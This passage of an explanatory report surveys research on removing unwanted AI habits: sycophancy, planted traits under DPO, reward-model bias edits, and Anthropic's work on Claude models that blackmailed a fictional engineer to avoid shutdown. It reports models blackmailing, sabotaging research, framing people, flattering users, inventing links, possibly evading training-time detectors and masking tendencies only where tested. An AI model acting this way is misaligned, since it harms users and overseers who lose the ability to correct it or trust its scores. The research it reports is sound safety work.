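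Anthropic then tried to fix the cause. It wrote artificial conversations about relationships that included the kinds of pushback that had led to flattery. Claude gave two responses to each, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's written principles for the model. Unlike the thumbs-up signal, this reward does not come from the person the model might be flattering.

In the test that followed, the new model continued real conversations in which earlier versions had already been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships, and it also improved on other subjects. This suggests that the correction generalized, but Anthropic changed many other things between the two models and says it cannot tell how much the new data contributed. The choice of test conversations may also have made Opus 4.7 look better, since a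 new model can do better where earlier models failed simply because it fails in different conversations.

Models still sometimes give in to pressure from users during long conversations, and a short test can miss this. *SPINE* (2026) tested whether models give in to a user who presses a false claim or a stereotype for 25 turns. On one of its two sets of questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra had never given in by the fifth turn but had done so in 20% of conversations by the 25th. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 9% to 21%. On the other set, DeepSeek V4 Pro went from 50% to 92%, but its figures can't be compared with the other two models' because the questions differed.

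There is also some evidence that sycophancy has worsened across the industry. *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (Gubailovsky, 2026), an article in the Russian magazine TechInsider, describes a Stanford study that retested 50 published quirks of language models on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half had practically disappeared from the newer models, but three had become stronger, including the tendency to agree with the user. This does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures, because the Stanford researchers tested models from many developers with prompts from earlier papers, while each company compared its own models on tests it had designed.

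## Experiments that correct the reward, the data or the representations

OpenAI found the rewards behind its models' talk of goblins and flattery of users only after users had encountered both habits. A developer who notices an unwanted preference in the training data earlier can try to stop the model from learning it. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Goodfire, tests four ways of doing this in the same training pipeline, so its results are easier to compare than those of separate teams. Goodfire studies the internal workings of neural networks.

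### How a small bonus becomes a common habit

In much of today's training, a developer rewards a model for good responses and penalizes it for moving too far from its original behavior. If training finds the best balance between the two, the result follows a formula:

π\*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Here x is a request, y is a possible response, and r(x, y) is the reward for that response. The original model gives the response with probability π₀(y|x), and the trained model gives it with probability π\*(y|x). β sets the strength of the penalty for change, so a smaller β lets the reward change the model more. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the probabilities are rescaled after the multiplication so that they add up to 1.

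The reward is in an exponent, so small differences in it can have large effects. Suppose 1% of the original model's responses mention goblins, and the reward gives those responses an unintended bonus of 0.2 but otherwise treats all responses alike. With β = 0.05, the bonus multiplies their weight by exp(4), or about 54.6. Training therefore raises the odds of a response mentioning goblins from 1:99 to 54.6:99, so about 36% of responses mention them. The table shows how this changes if the developer subtracts from the bonus.

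| Amount subtracted | Remaining bonus | Responses with goblins after training |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 | 36% |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 2.7% |
| 0.20 | 0 | 1% |
| 0.25 | −0.05 | 0.4% |

Removing three quarters of the bonus removes nearly all of the habit. Removing slightly too much makes the model mention goblins less often than it did originally. That hardly matters for goblins, but it would matter for a useful behavior, such as agreeing with a user who is right.

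Banning a word works differently because it leaves the preference for creatures unchanged. Suppose half of the 36% say "goblin" and the other half say "gremlin". If the developer blocks every response that contains "goblin" and has the model draw another, the share of responses that say "gremlin" rises from 18% to 22%, as the near-synonym partly replaces the banned word.

Real rewards combine many qualities, such as accuracy, politeness and length. If the qualities are independent, the reward is a sum of terms, and each term multiplies an output's probability by its own factor. A developer could then cancel one factor without changing the others. Bhalla and colleagues assume independence in their corrections, and they attribute most of their failures to this assumption because real qualities overlap.

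### Four ways to remove the bonus

The experiments used direct preference optimization (DPO), a kind of training that needs no separate reward model. Each example contains a request, a chosen response and a rejected one, and training makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. The choices imply a reward, so the formula still applies. If the chosen responses mention goblins more often than the rejected ones do, the implied reward includes an unintended bonus for mentioning goblins.

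Bhalla and colleagues compared four corrections:

- **Data filtering** removes the examples that reward the trait, or only the words that express it. In related work, Goodfire also tried swapping the chosen and rejected labels on 30,000 suspect examples instead of deleting them.
- **Reward shaping** replaces the reward r with r − λs, where s measures how strongly a response expresses the trait and λ sets how much to subtract. In the goblin example, s would be 1 for a response with a goblin and 0 for any other, and λ would be 0.15.
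- **Steering during training** pushes the model's internal activity toward the trait while it learns.
- **Inoculation prompting** adds a request for the trait to the training prompts. The prompt for goblins asked for the word "3–6 times as colorful metaphors for problems and edge cases".

The last two methods encourage the trait the developer wants to avoid, which seems counterintuitive. The encouragement makes the chosen responses more probable before the model has learned anything, so training needs to change the weights less. The developer then removes the prompt or the push, and if the method has worked, the trait disappears too.

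Steering and reward shaping both need a way to detect the trait inside the model. The team usually found a direction for the trait by comparing the model's average internal activity with and without it, as in affine concept editing. A response's score is how far its activity extends along that direction.

### Teaching a model to talk about goblins

To test the corrections on traits with a known cause, Bhalla and colleagues first trained the traits into Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, using Dolci, a public collection of training data. They altered about 5% of the data at each of two stages. For supervised fine-tuning, they rewrote about 87,000 example responses to show a trait. For DPO, they replaced 13,680 pairs so that the chosen response showed the trait and the rejected one was neutral. They did this for five traits: talking about goblins, relentless cheerfulness, refusing to take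 a position, bureaucratic formality and overconfidence.

Five percent was enough for the goblin model to bring up goblins in half of its answers to a set of tests that mostly cover mathematics and reasoning. When a user asked it to explain sarcoidosis, a disease that often affects the lungs, in terms suitable for a five-year-old, the model described "tiny, sneaky goblins" making clumps in a pillow. A model trained on the same data with reward shaping described clumps of cells, like balls of cotton.

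Reward shaping, steering and inoculation prompting all reduced the traits substantially, though the size of the reduction varied by trait. Filtering was less reliable because the team filtered single words, as Rathi and Radford had done with medicine, and four of the five traits don't depend on particular words. A filter can drop "henceforth" from a bureaucratic sentence, but the model still learns from the sentence's long clauses and stiff grammar.

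The conditions favored every method. The researchers knew which trait they had planted, and the same model, GPT-4.1-mini, wrote both the altered data and the examples used to find the trait's direction. On 200 new prompts, the goblin direction perfectly separated responses with the trait from those without it, but a developer who finds an unexpected habit will rarely have such an accurate detector.

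Removing a trait also doesn't guarantee a better answer. In another experiment, the planted trait was excessive hedging. When a user asked about a case in which someone had falsified the testimony of more than 200 doctors to get marijuana banned, the hedging model gave a heavily qualified guess. With reward shaping, the model replied that the case was "widely recognized" as *United States v. Dudley and Stephens*, but the real Dudley and Stephens case is English and concerns cannibalism at sea.

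### Bold text and other formatting

Word-level filtering did much better on habits that the team had not planted. Ordinary DPO on Dolci makes the model use more bold text, emoji, horizontal lines, tables and em dashes. Bhalla and colleagues tried to prevent these habits one at a time and measured the results by counting the characters, without relying on a judge. Filtering words and shaping the reward gave the strongest and most consistent results. With a suitable detector, both methods brought formatting back to about its level before DPO, with little loss of test accuracy. Bold text takes up only short stretches of a response, so a filter can drop those and keep most of the sentence.

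But a correction aimed at one habit usually reduced the others too. Detectors trained to find bold text had partly learned to find heavy formatting in general, so a developer who wanted fewer emoji would also have lost tables. Some combinations left the model with less formatting than it had before DPO.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's activity into thousands of narrow features, one of which might respond only to bold text. These features gave more selective detectors. Corrections based on them disturbed the other habits less but removed less of the habit they targeted. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the features are too narrow. If one responds to bold text in web formatting and another to bold text in scientific documents, correcting the first leaves the second in place.

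### Predicting habits before training

All four corrections require the developer to know what to correct. Nobody can read 260,000 preference pairs looking for bad lessons, so Bhalla and colleagues built an audit that searches for them:

1. A sparse autoencoder records which features are active in each chosen and rejected response.
2. The audit groups features that tend to occur together, and separately groups pairs whose responses cover similar topics.
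3. Within each topic, it measures how much more often each group of features appears in chosen responses than in rejected ones, and subtracts the same measure for the rest of the data.
4. It keeps the differences that point the same way in both halves of the data. A language model writes a label for each group, and a person reviews the list.

The subtraction in the third step matters because chosen responses may simply be longer, which would make almost any feature look rewarded.

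The team then trained the model and compared the predicted changes with the real ones. The predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much each group of features changed (R² = 0.9). A second version of the audit, which had an R² of 0.58, starts from types of request instead of types of response, so it can find behaviors that appear only in certain conversations. Many of the request types it found make up only about 0.1% of the data, which may be too little to change the model noticeably.

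An R² of 0.9 is impressive, but the test conditions were favorable because the requests came from Dolci itself and the same sparse autoencoder produced the predictions and measured the outcomes. The audit might do worse on requests unlike those in the training data. It also needs access that outsiders seldom have, and nobody outside OpenAI could run it on ChatGPT, for example. Ai2, the research institute that released Dolci, points out that Goodfire needed the preference data, intermediate versions of the model and the training recipes.

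Goodfire presents the audit as a way to trace a behavior to the data responsible for it, and used it to find several sets of problematic examples in Dolci. In some pairs, the chosen response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. In others, a user asked a muddled physics question and the chosen response opened with praise. One such response told a user annoyed by definitions of the photon that the concern was "profoundly valid". When users asked for resources on sensitive subjects, the data favored responses full of links, and models trained on these examples learned to make links up.

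### Restoring refusals

DPO on Dolci made models more likely to help with harmful requests, as the audit predicted. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with the best setting of each correction. The last column is the average accuracy on 17 tests of reasoning and knowledge.

| Training | Harmful responses | Harmless requests answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 15.7% | 88.8% | 40.4% |
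| DPO, no correction | 21.7% | 98.8% | 43.4% |
| DPO with filtering | 15.6% | 96.0% | 42.9% |
| DPO with steering | 5.9% | 82.0% | 42.8% |
| DPO with reward shaping | 4.0% | 84.4% | 42.5% |

Filtering out the 5% of pairs that most strongly rewarded compliance over refusal returned harmful responses to their earlier level and kept most of DPO's gains. Reward shaping reduced harmful responses much further, because a developer can subtract more reward for compliance than the data added, which turns a penalty on refusals into a bonus. But the model also refused nearly 16% of harmless requests, compared with about 1% after uncorrected DPO. A milder setting cut harmful responses from 14.3% to 3.4% on a larger model, OLMo 3.1 32B, which still answered 96.4% of harmless requests. The two experiments differ in more than the setting, but the strength of the correction clearly needs tuning.

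Inoculation prompting, which had worked on the planted traits, rarely helped here, and the team dropped it. In its usual form, steering pushed the model's activity while the model processed the chosen responses. Afterward, the refusal direction influenced the model's behavior less than before, as if training had compensated for the push. Steering on the rejected responses worked better. With it, 8.8% of a 70-billion-parameter model's responses were harmful, compared with 17.9% with the usual form and 19.7% with no correction.

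Using a detector in training carries a similar risk, since the model could learn to keep the bad behavior and change only the activity that the detector measures. For the refusal experiments, Bhalla and colleagues computed all the scores once, from a copy of the model made before DPO, so the model could not lower a score by changing its own activity. *Don't Fight Backprop*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with two members of the team, describes the same precaution in Goodfire's work on invented facts. The detector ran on a frozen copy, in the hope that learning to stop inventing facts would be easier than learning to evade detection. This makes evasion harder but not impossible, because the model can still learn to write text that the frozen detector misclassifies.

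### Habits too narrow to correct

The corrections mostly failed on the habits found by the second version of the audit. The table gives the best result for each habit, measured on 100 requests.

| Habit | Before DPO | After DPO | After the best correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the benchmark described in a prompt | 8% | 25% | 23% |
| Features of a crude fan-fiction genre (average score) | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 |
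| Invented links | 37 | 412 | 354 |
| Praise for nonsensical physics questions (1–7 scale) | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 |

Only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable, and it undid just 15% of the increase. The team achieved it by deleting all 9,732 pairs whose chosen response matched a search for web addresses. The model evidently also learned to invent links from something else, perhaps a general preference for responses that look well researched.

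Bhalla and colleagues give a similar explanation for the fan fiction. Deleting the relevant examples from the DPO data barely helped, and the team found many more in the data for the earlier training stage. DPO on other subjects could have strengthened what the model had already learned from that earlier data. The flattery also began before DPO, since the model already scored high on general tests of sycophancy. Stronger reward shaping reduced flattery only to its pre-DPO level, and then began to damage accuracy.

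To test whether the problem was a lack of data on the trait, the team used reward shaping to encourage a poetic style, but only on the roughly 6,400 pairs whose chosen response was creative writing. The model's stories and poems used more imagery, and its other answers hardly changed. A correction can therefore be confined to one kind of request, as long as enough of the data shows the trait clearly.

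### Biases that one edit can reduce in a reward model

When developers use a separate reward model, as many do, the unwanted bonus is in that model's scores. Correcting the reward model is an upstream fix for every chatbot trained with it, even if the correction doesn't change the reward model's weights.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five public reward models: four recent ones and an older one based on the language model DeBERTa. They tested which biases disappear when they remove a single direction from a model's activity. To find the direction for length, they compared long and short correct answers to the same mathematics problems. The edit sets a response's component along that direction to zero just before the model computes its score. Karvonen and Marks had found that zeroing a direction throughout a language model could wreck it, but this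 edit acts only once, and a reward model only has to produce one number.

For the length test, the team gave each reward model an incorrect solution to a problem and a correct one, which came in a short version averaging 171 words and a long version averaging 477. The older model favored length. It did no better than chance when the correct solution was short, but much better when it was long. Several of the recent models were biased against length and sometimes preferred a wrong solution to a long correct one. Their developers had chosen the training data to remove the familiar preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can overcorrect. The edit narrowed the accuracy gap between short and long correct solutions, whichever length a model favored.

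The reward models also penalized answers that expressed uncertainty. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", their accuracy in picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. After the edit, each model preferred the direct version when it could identify the correct answer and the hedged version when it could not, as a developer would want. Most models also preferred answers in certain positions on a list, and the edit reduced this bias in three of the five.

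Combining all three edits lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues call this no worse than the original, but they had allowed for a loss of up to five points, about the gap between the top five models on the leaderboard. The benefit for choosing responses was also small. When the reward models picked the best of 64 answers to new mathematics problems, the influence of length almost vanished and accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

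How much of a direction to remove depends on the model. In one test, the team attached a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and checked whether the reward model preferred high confidence on questions it could answer correctly. The table shows the correlation between the preferred label and correctness, where 1 is ideal and 0 means the preferred label is unrelated to correctness.

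| Reward model | No edit | Half removed | All removed | 1.5 times removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |

Removing the direction completely doubled the first model's score and cut the third model's by more than half. The direction seems to combine a crude preference for confidence with information about whether the answer is right, in proportions that vary by model.

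### Biases that resist a simple edit

The same treatment did not work as well for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a suggestion from the user. When the suggestion was wrong, the models preferred the response that agreed with it 24% to 63% of the time. Removing an agreement direction reduced this, but with side effects such as weakening the models' preference for agreeing with users who were right. A reward model should favor agreement when the user is right, but its activations look much the same whether the user is right or wrong.

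The reward models' scores also tend to rise or fall with how typical a response's style is of one language model compared with others. The correlations average only about 0.1 but reach 0.2 to 0.4 for some models, which may mean that some chatbots score higher for a familiar style. Fein and colleagues consider this bias, like sycophancy, too entangled with content for a single direction to capture.

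### Editing neurons and searching for unnamed biases

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, edit individual neurons instead of a direction. They find neurons whose activity rises or falls with five surface features of a response: length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text and words copied from the request. When the reward model scores a new response, they fix those neurons, less than 2% of the total, at their median values. The rest of the network then receives the same values from those neurons for every response.

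The usual remedy for length bias is to deduct points for every character. The table compares the two on FsfairX, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, using pairs in which the better response is longer or shorter than the worse one.

| Correction | Accuracy, better response longer | Accuracy, better response shorter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 77.9% |
| Deduction for length | 93.5% | 85.1% |
| Neuron edit | 95.3% | 78.0% |

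The neuron edit avoids the loss in the first column but yields almost no improvement in the second. On pairs where a preference for more paragraphs would mislead the model, accuracy fell slightly, from 75.6% to 74.9%. Shinoda and colleagues suspect that the edits for different biases interfere with one another.

Shinoda and colleagues used a 2-billion-parameter reward model to choose the preference data for training Llama-3-8B. Editing the reward model raised the trained chatbot's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 47.5% to 50.1%, slightly above the 49.6% it reached when a 70-billion-parameter reward model chose the data. The chatbot's answers did not get shorter, so the gain probably didn't come from reduced length bias. With Gemma-2-9B, the same edit lowered the win rate slightly.

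Both teams chose their biases in advance, whereas He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, train a language model to propose explanations for a reward model's scores without a fixed list. Given two responses, it names behaviors that might account for the higher score. A behavior passes the test if the lower-scoring response scores higher with it added and the higher-scoring response scores lower with it removed. The researchers then train the explainer to favor explanations that pass. For the reward model FsfairX, this raised the share that passed from 32% to 48% in one version of the explainer, compared with 36% for explanations from GPT-4o.

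To correct a bias found this way, He and colleagues rewrite the worse response in a pair to include the superficial behavior, leave the better one unchanged and train the reward model to keep preferring it. They report that this makes the reward model harder to game and largely preserves its general ability. But the rewriting adds the behavior only to rejected responses, so a reward model could learn to penalize it everywhere, as several recent models apparently did with length. Someone also has to decide which of the discovered behaviors are unrelated to quality. A cheerful opening probably is, but a detailed explanation may be padding in one answer and the most useful part of another.

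## Training Claude on the failing test or on the reasons for acting well

A developer can count words or bold text in training data, but some faults have no such marker. In 2025, Anthropic found that in a fictional scenario, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways the company tried to correct this. One was to train Claude on dilemmas much like those in the test it had failed, and the other was to train it on conversations and documents that explain why some actions are better than others. Both are upstream corrections, but the first improved Claude's test score without improving its behavior much elsewhere.

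### Blackmail in a fictional office

The test, which researchers call a honeypot, gives a model a job in an invented organization, tools such as email, and an unethical way to achieve its goal. In one version, the model's instructions tell it to serve American interests. The model then reads emails showing that an employee named Kyle is about to wipe it, with his bosses' approval, and that Kyle is having an affair. Models that chose blackmail often recognized what they were doing. One called it "an ethical gray area" and went ahead because "the stakes are high".

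Two other honeypots give the model a chance to sabotage research or to frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across all three. Other companies' models had also misbehaved in such scenarios.

### Gaps in the safety training

Anthropic considered three explanations. Its safety training might have rewarded this behavior by accident, or training for other skills might have produced it as a side effect. Kutasov and colleagues favor the third, which is that the safety training had a gap. Nearly all of it consisted of ordinary chats in which the model used no tools. They argue that in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on habits from pretraining, its initial training on a huge body of text, and responded to the test as if it were the opening of one of the many science fiction stories in that text about badly behaved AIs. OpenAI's *How far does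 alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a similar concern, "self-fulfilling misalignment", in which writing about dangerous AI teaches models how people expect an AI to act.

Two experiments support this explanation. In a scenario about cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 committed sabotage much more often when the AI had a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude", as if the safety training had attached partly to the character named Claude. Training on 14 million tokens of fictional stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misconduct considerably, even though the stories did not target blackmail or the other honeypots.

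However, the stories might have helped whatever the original cause was. Kutasov and colleagues also note that Claude's behavior kept improving during reinforcement learning, which they take as evidence against the first two explanations. But that experiment used only exercises designed to make the model harmless, so it could not show whether training for coding or other skills had contributed.

### Correct behavior, with and without reasons

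In its first attempt, Anthropic had Claude write tens of thousands of dilemmas with the same structure as the honeypots, then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not misbehave. Misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%, even though the training situations were very similar to the test.

The team then improved the responses by generating them with system prompts that encouraged good conduct. In the most effective prompt, the team told the model to think carefully about the role of AI, be open about its uncertainty and leave final decisions to humans. The team deleted the prompt before training so the model would learn to respond that way without it. In the new responses, the assistant still refused to misbehave but more often explained why. In one transcript, it notes that altering performance data would be falsification, then looks for a proper way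 to challenge an unfair evaluation. Training on these responses reduced misconduct to about 3%.

| Training data | Amount | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas with correct behavior | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Dilemmas with correct behavior and ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
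| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The reasoning in these examples was part of the visible answer, since the team had turned off the model's separate thinking mode.

Training the model on well-behaved responses to prompts that told it to "stop at nothing to achieve your goals" lowered misconduct further. This is roughly the reverse of inoculation prompting, because the instruction makes a good response less likely, so training has to change the model more.

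### Advice for people with dilemmas

In the last dataset in the table, the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. The user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. In one example, a security architect for a power grid says attacks now move faster than staff can respond. Staff must approve any defensive measure that might affect more than 10% of the network, a rule adopted after an automated response cut off 47,000 customers. The architect asks how far to raise the limit. Claude declines to pick a number and asks whether anyone has fixed the cause of the earlier outage. It suggests letting software take small, reversible steps immediately while people approve anything that could seriously disrupt service.

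These conversations look much less like the honeypots than the synthetic dilemmas do, yet 3 million tokens of them worked as well as 85 million tokens of dilemmas. After this training, a model in the Kyle scenario considered five options, rejected blackmail as manipulative, and accepted that the company's leaders had the right to replace it.

The model trained on advice also did better when Kutasov and colleagues ran an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which looks for a wider range of misconduct. That model had the best overall score, ahead of the models trained on the smaller and larger sets of dilemmas.

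Training on the advice worked only when the responses were very good. To produce them, Claude wrote a user's request and revised it, then answered it with a system prompt based on Anthropic's constitution, a long statement of how Claude should think and behave. Claude was then given the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer. Misconduct was 2% without the revision of the request, within the margin of error of the full method, but 19% without the rewrite of the answer, close to the 22% with no added training.

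The comparison between dilemmas and advice is harder to interpret because Kutasov and colleagues describe a rewriting step for the advice but not for the dilemmas. Training on advice may have worked better partly because its answers were better. A fairer test would rewrite the responses to the dilemmas in the same way and compare the two on the audit. The existing results are better evidence that reasons matter than that advice is the best way to teach them.

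### When a low score is misleading

Suppose a model misbehaves in 22% of honeypots and 10% of untested situations. Training it on similar honeypots lowers the rate to 1% in honeypots but only to 9% in untested situations. The developer can no longer detect the problem from the test, although the model misbehaves almost as often as before outside it.

Kutasov and colleagues consider training on the test risky for this reason. In their experiments, it suppressed misconduct on the honeypots but did not reduce it on the audit's measures. They also cite Claude Sonnet 4.5. It and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on the synthetic dilemmas. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was near zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the two Claude 4.6 models in situations far from its training data. The later models differ from Sonnet 4.5 in many ways, so this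 comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4.

They make an exception for narrow faults, such as a weakness to one jailbreak, a trick that gets a model past its safeguards. The test covers most of the problem there, so training on similar examples is sensible. Blackmail in a fictional office matters mainly as a sign of how the model might act in other situations, and correcting it only in the office would leave the model's behavior in those situations unchanged.

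Working toward a test score can produce a fix that holds beyond the test. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods that raised scores on public safety benchmarks for ten faults, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also reduced the faults on a benchmark the agents had not optimized for and in audits with longer conversations. Each agent had to improve several benchmarks at once while largely preserving the model's general ability, which may have ruled out fixes that suited only one test. The agents also used the scores to choose among methods, which is different from training a model on near copies of the test.

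### Constitution documents, stories and unused tools

Anthropic also tried to change what the model had learned in pretraining. It generated documents about the constitution in the style of blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, then trained a base model (one that has finished pretraining but has not yet been trained to chat) on them. The documents taught the constitution's contents better than the same material rewritten as questions and answers. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that models usually learn facts from documents, whereas unfamiliar claims in a chat may teach a model that the assistant invents answers.

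Training on a large collection of these documents, emphasizing stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The 65% covers only blackmail and comes from a model that had received only general chat training, so it can't be compared with the 22% for Sonnet 4.

In a separate test, the team added about 12,000 of the stories to its other documents, which reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Many described ordinary difficult conversations and narrated the AI's thoughts as it set boundaries, handled self-criticism or stayed calm. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether this psychological detail matters or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would work as well.

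The gains from the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning on a smaller Claude model. But the model still answered differently when asked what "Claude" thinks than when asked what "you" think. Claude Opus 4.5 had the same inconsistency, which suggests that the model had not fully adopted the character the documents described.

A third method changed existing safety exercises, most of which contained a harmful request or an attempted jailbreak. The team kept the user's message the same but added descriptions of tools, none of them useful for the request, and made the system prompts more varied. With these changes, misconduct on the honeypots fell somewhat faster during training. The exercises still had a human user and required no independent action, so even a superficial resemblance to office work seems to have helped the safety training carry over. The new system prompts may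 also have contributed.

### A developer testing its own models

Anthropic built the models, the honeypots and the audit, and outsiders cannot rerun the experiments. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their results may depend on undocumented details of the company's training. They also tried many versions of their datasets and relied heavily on honeypot scores to compare them. Even the advice data, which contains no honeypots, was therefore chosen partly for its honeypot scores, so its result on the separate audit matters more than its 1% on the honeypots.

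OpenAI researchers have found that good behavior can spread in a similar way. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction in realistic conversations, which made up 5% of the data in that stage of training. A comparison model was trained with the same amount of computing but only on standard data. The model trained on the traits did better on 44 of 53 outside evaluations, and its average advantage across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Its gains were statistically significant on 30 evaluations and its declines on three.

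In another run, Jagadeesh and colleagues limited the added conversations to health. That model improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests for cheating on programming tasks and for deceptive reasoning. Because the comparison was controlled, this is stronger evidence of generalization than Anthropic's comparisons between released models. But OpenAI, like Anthropic, tested its own models, partly on internal evaluations, and it did not compare broad training with training on the tests themselves.

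Most of Anthropic's experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are now old models. This helped, because both had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so it could not have been in their pretraining data. A newer model might recognize the scenario and behave well for that reason. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on these honeypots, but Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out harmful actions in situations their tests don't cover.

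### Documents against examples in open models

Experiments on open models let outsiders check whether training on documents about good conduct has a lasting effect. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of training, which they call alignment midtraining because it usually comes between pretraining and chat training. They confirmed that when later training examples fit more than one motive, the documents a model was trained on earlier can determine which motive it learns, a result they credit to *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li and colleagues, May 2026).

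In their main experiment, models assigned ships to trade routes. The researchers first gave some models documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and gave others documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. They then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximizing profit meant choosing the same ship, and tested them on cases where the two conflicted. They also repeated the experiment after replacing 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that contradicted the documents. The table shows the results for GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model they used.

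| Documents read | Choices matching the documents, all examples ambiguous | Choices matching the documents, 2% contradictory |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% |
| Profit | 92% | 46% |

The 164 examples outweighed 190 million tokens of training that included the documents. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, but in ordinary chat it still endorsed the charter about as often as the model that followed it 90% of the time. A developer who only asked the models about their values would have missed the change.

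The documents also helped only partly with rules that the later examples didn't cover. In one experiment, every example followed the charter's seven rules, but only five of them ever affected the choice. GLM-4.5-Air complied with the other two 53% of the time when trained on the documents and 19% when not. For Gemma 3 27B, the rates were 37% and 26%. The gain shrank when Baines and colleagues replaced documents showing those two rules in action with descriptions of the rules.

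Replacing imitation with reinforcement learning also weakened the effect. In a Gemma 4 model that answered without first reasoning, the documents' effect on charter-following fell from 34% to 8%. Anthropic had found that its gains survived reinforcement learning, but its exercises rewarded harmless behavior, which is consistent with its constitution. The ship exercises rewarded choices that fit either motive. The results suggest that documents work best when later training supports the same values. Baines and colleagues caution that AI companies may use different methods from theirs.

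Training on documents may be a poor defense against bad rewards in particular. *Teaching Claude Why* does not claim that its methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when training rewards cheating. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that training on synthetic documents does not prevent the broader misbehavior that can follow from such cheating.

### Anthropic's later assessment

Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, was less optimistic. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. By then, Anthropic had been using its newer methods on production models since Opus 4.5, but Lindsey cites recent cases in which Claude and other AI systems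 attacked real people's computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

Both accounts can be right. Kutasov and colleagues reported the best datasets from many attempts, while Lindsey described how such training often turns out. Training on the same kind of advice data led to 1% misconduct with one rewriting step and 19% without it, so an ordinary attempt could easily fail.

Developers also have trouble predicting which lessons will generalize. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) examined 66 values that developers want models to have and measured how training a model on one value changed its behavior on others. A model's internal activity while applying the values predicted these effects significantly better than written descriptions of the values did. Similar descriptions of two values may therefore be a poor guide to whether training on one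 will improve the other.

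## Tests that separate a hidden tendency from a removed one

Masking suppresses a tendency where someone measures it but leaves it active in other situations, while removal eliminates it everywhere. Both should produce the same score on the original test, so a good score does not show that the tendency is gone. The results should differ once an evaluator changes the test conditions.

| What the evaluator does | If the tendency is masked | If it is removed | Access needed |
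|---|---|---|---|
| Turns off the system prompt or filter | The skew returns | It stays away | Control of the constraint |
| Changes the format, task or details | The skew returns in some settings | It stays away | Ordinary use |
| Measures associations or choices instead of stated views | They are still skewed | They are balanced too | Ordinary use, sometimes word probabilities |
| Swaps the internal signal for a group | Decisions change | Decisions stay the same | The model's internals |
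| Trains the model a little more | The skew returns quickly | It returns no faster than in a model that never had it | The weights or a fine-tuning service |
| Changes what the model has learned about its grader | Good behavior depends on the grader | Good behavior continues | The weights or a fine-tuning service |

Many corrections fall between the two columns because they weaken a tendency without eliminating it. One clear return of the skew shows that a correction was incomplete, but nobody can test every situation, so the evidence for removal is many failed attempts to bring the skew back.

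### Lifting the constraint

The simplest test is to run the same cases with and without the constraint. Imana and colleagues did this from outside Meta by adding and removing the housing label on an ad. If the skew returns without the constraint, the constraint was suppressing it. If it doesn't return, a refusal rule trained into the model may still be hiding it, since deleting the system prompt doesn't remove such a rule.

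Deleting a whole system prompt can give misleading results, because the prompt usually contains other instructions. GPT-5.5 gave fewer one-sided political answers without the Washington Post's prompt, but that prompt had also limited the length of answers, which may have affected the result. Deleting only the relevant lines is better. The evaluator should also count refusals separately, because refusing a case doesn't show that the model would treat it fairly.

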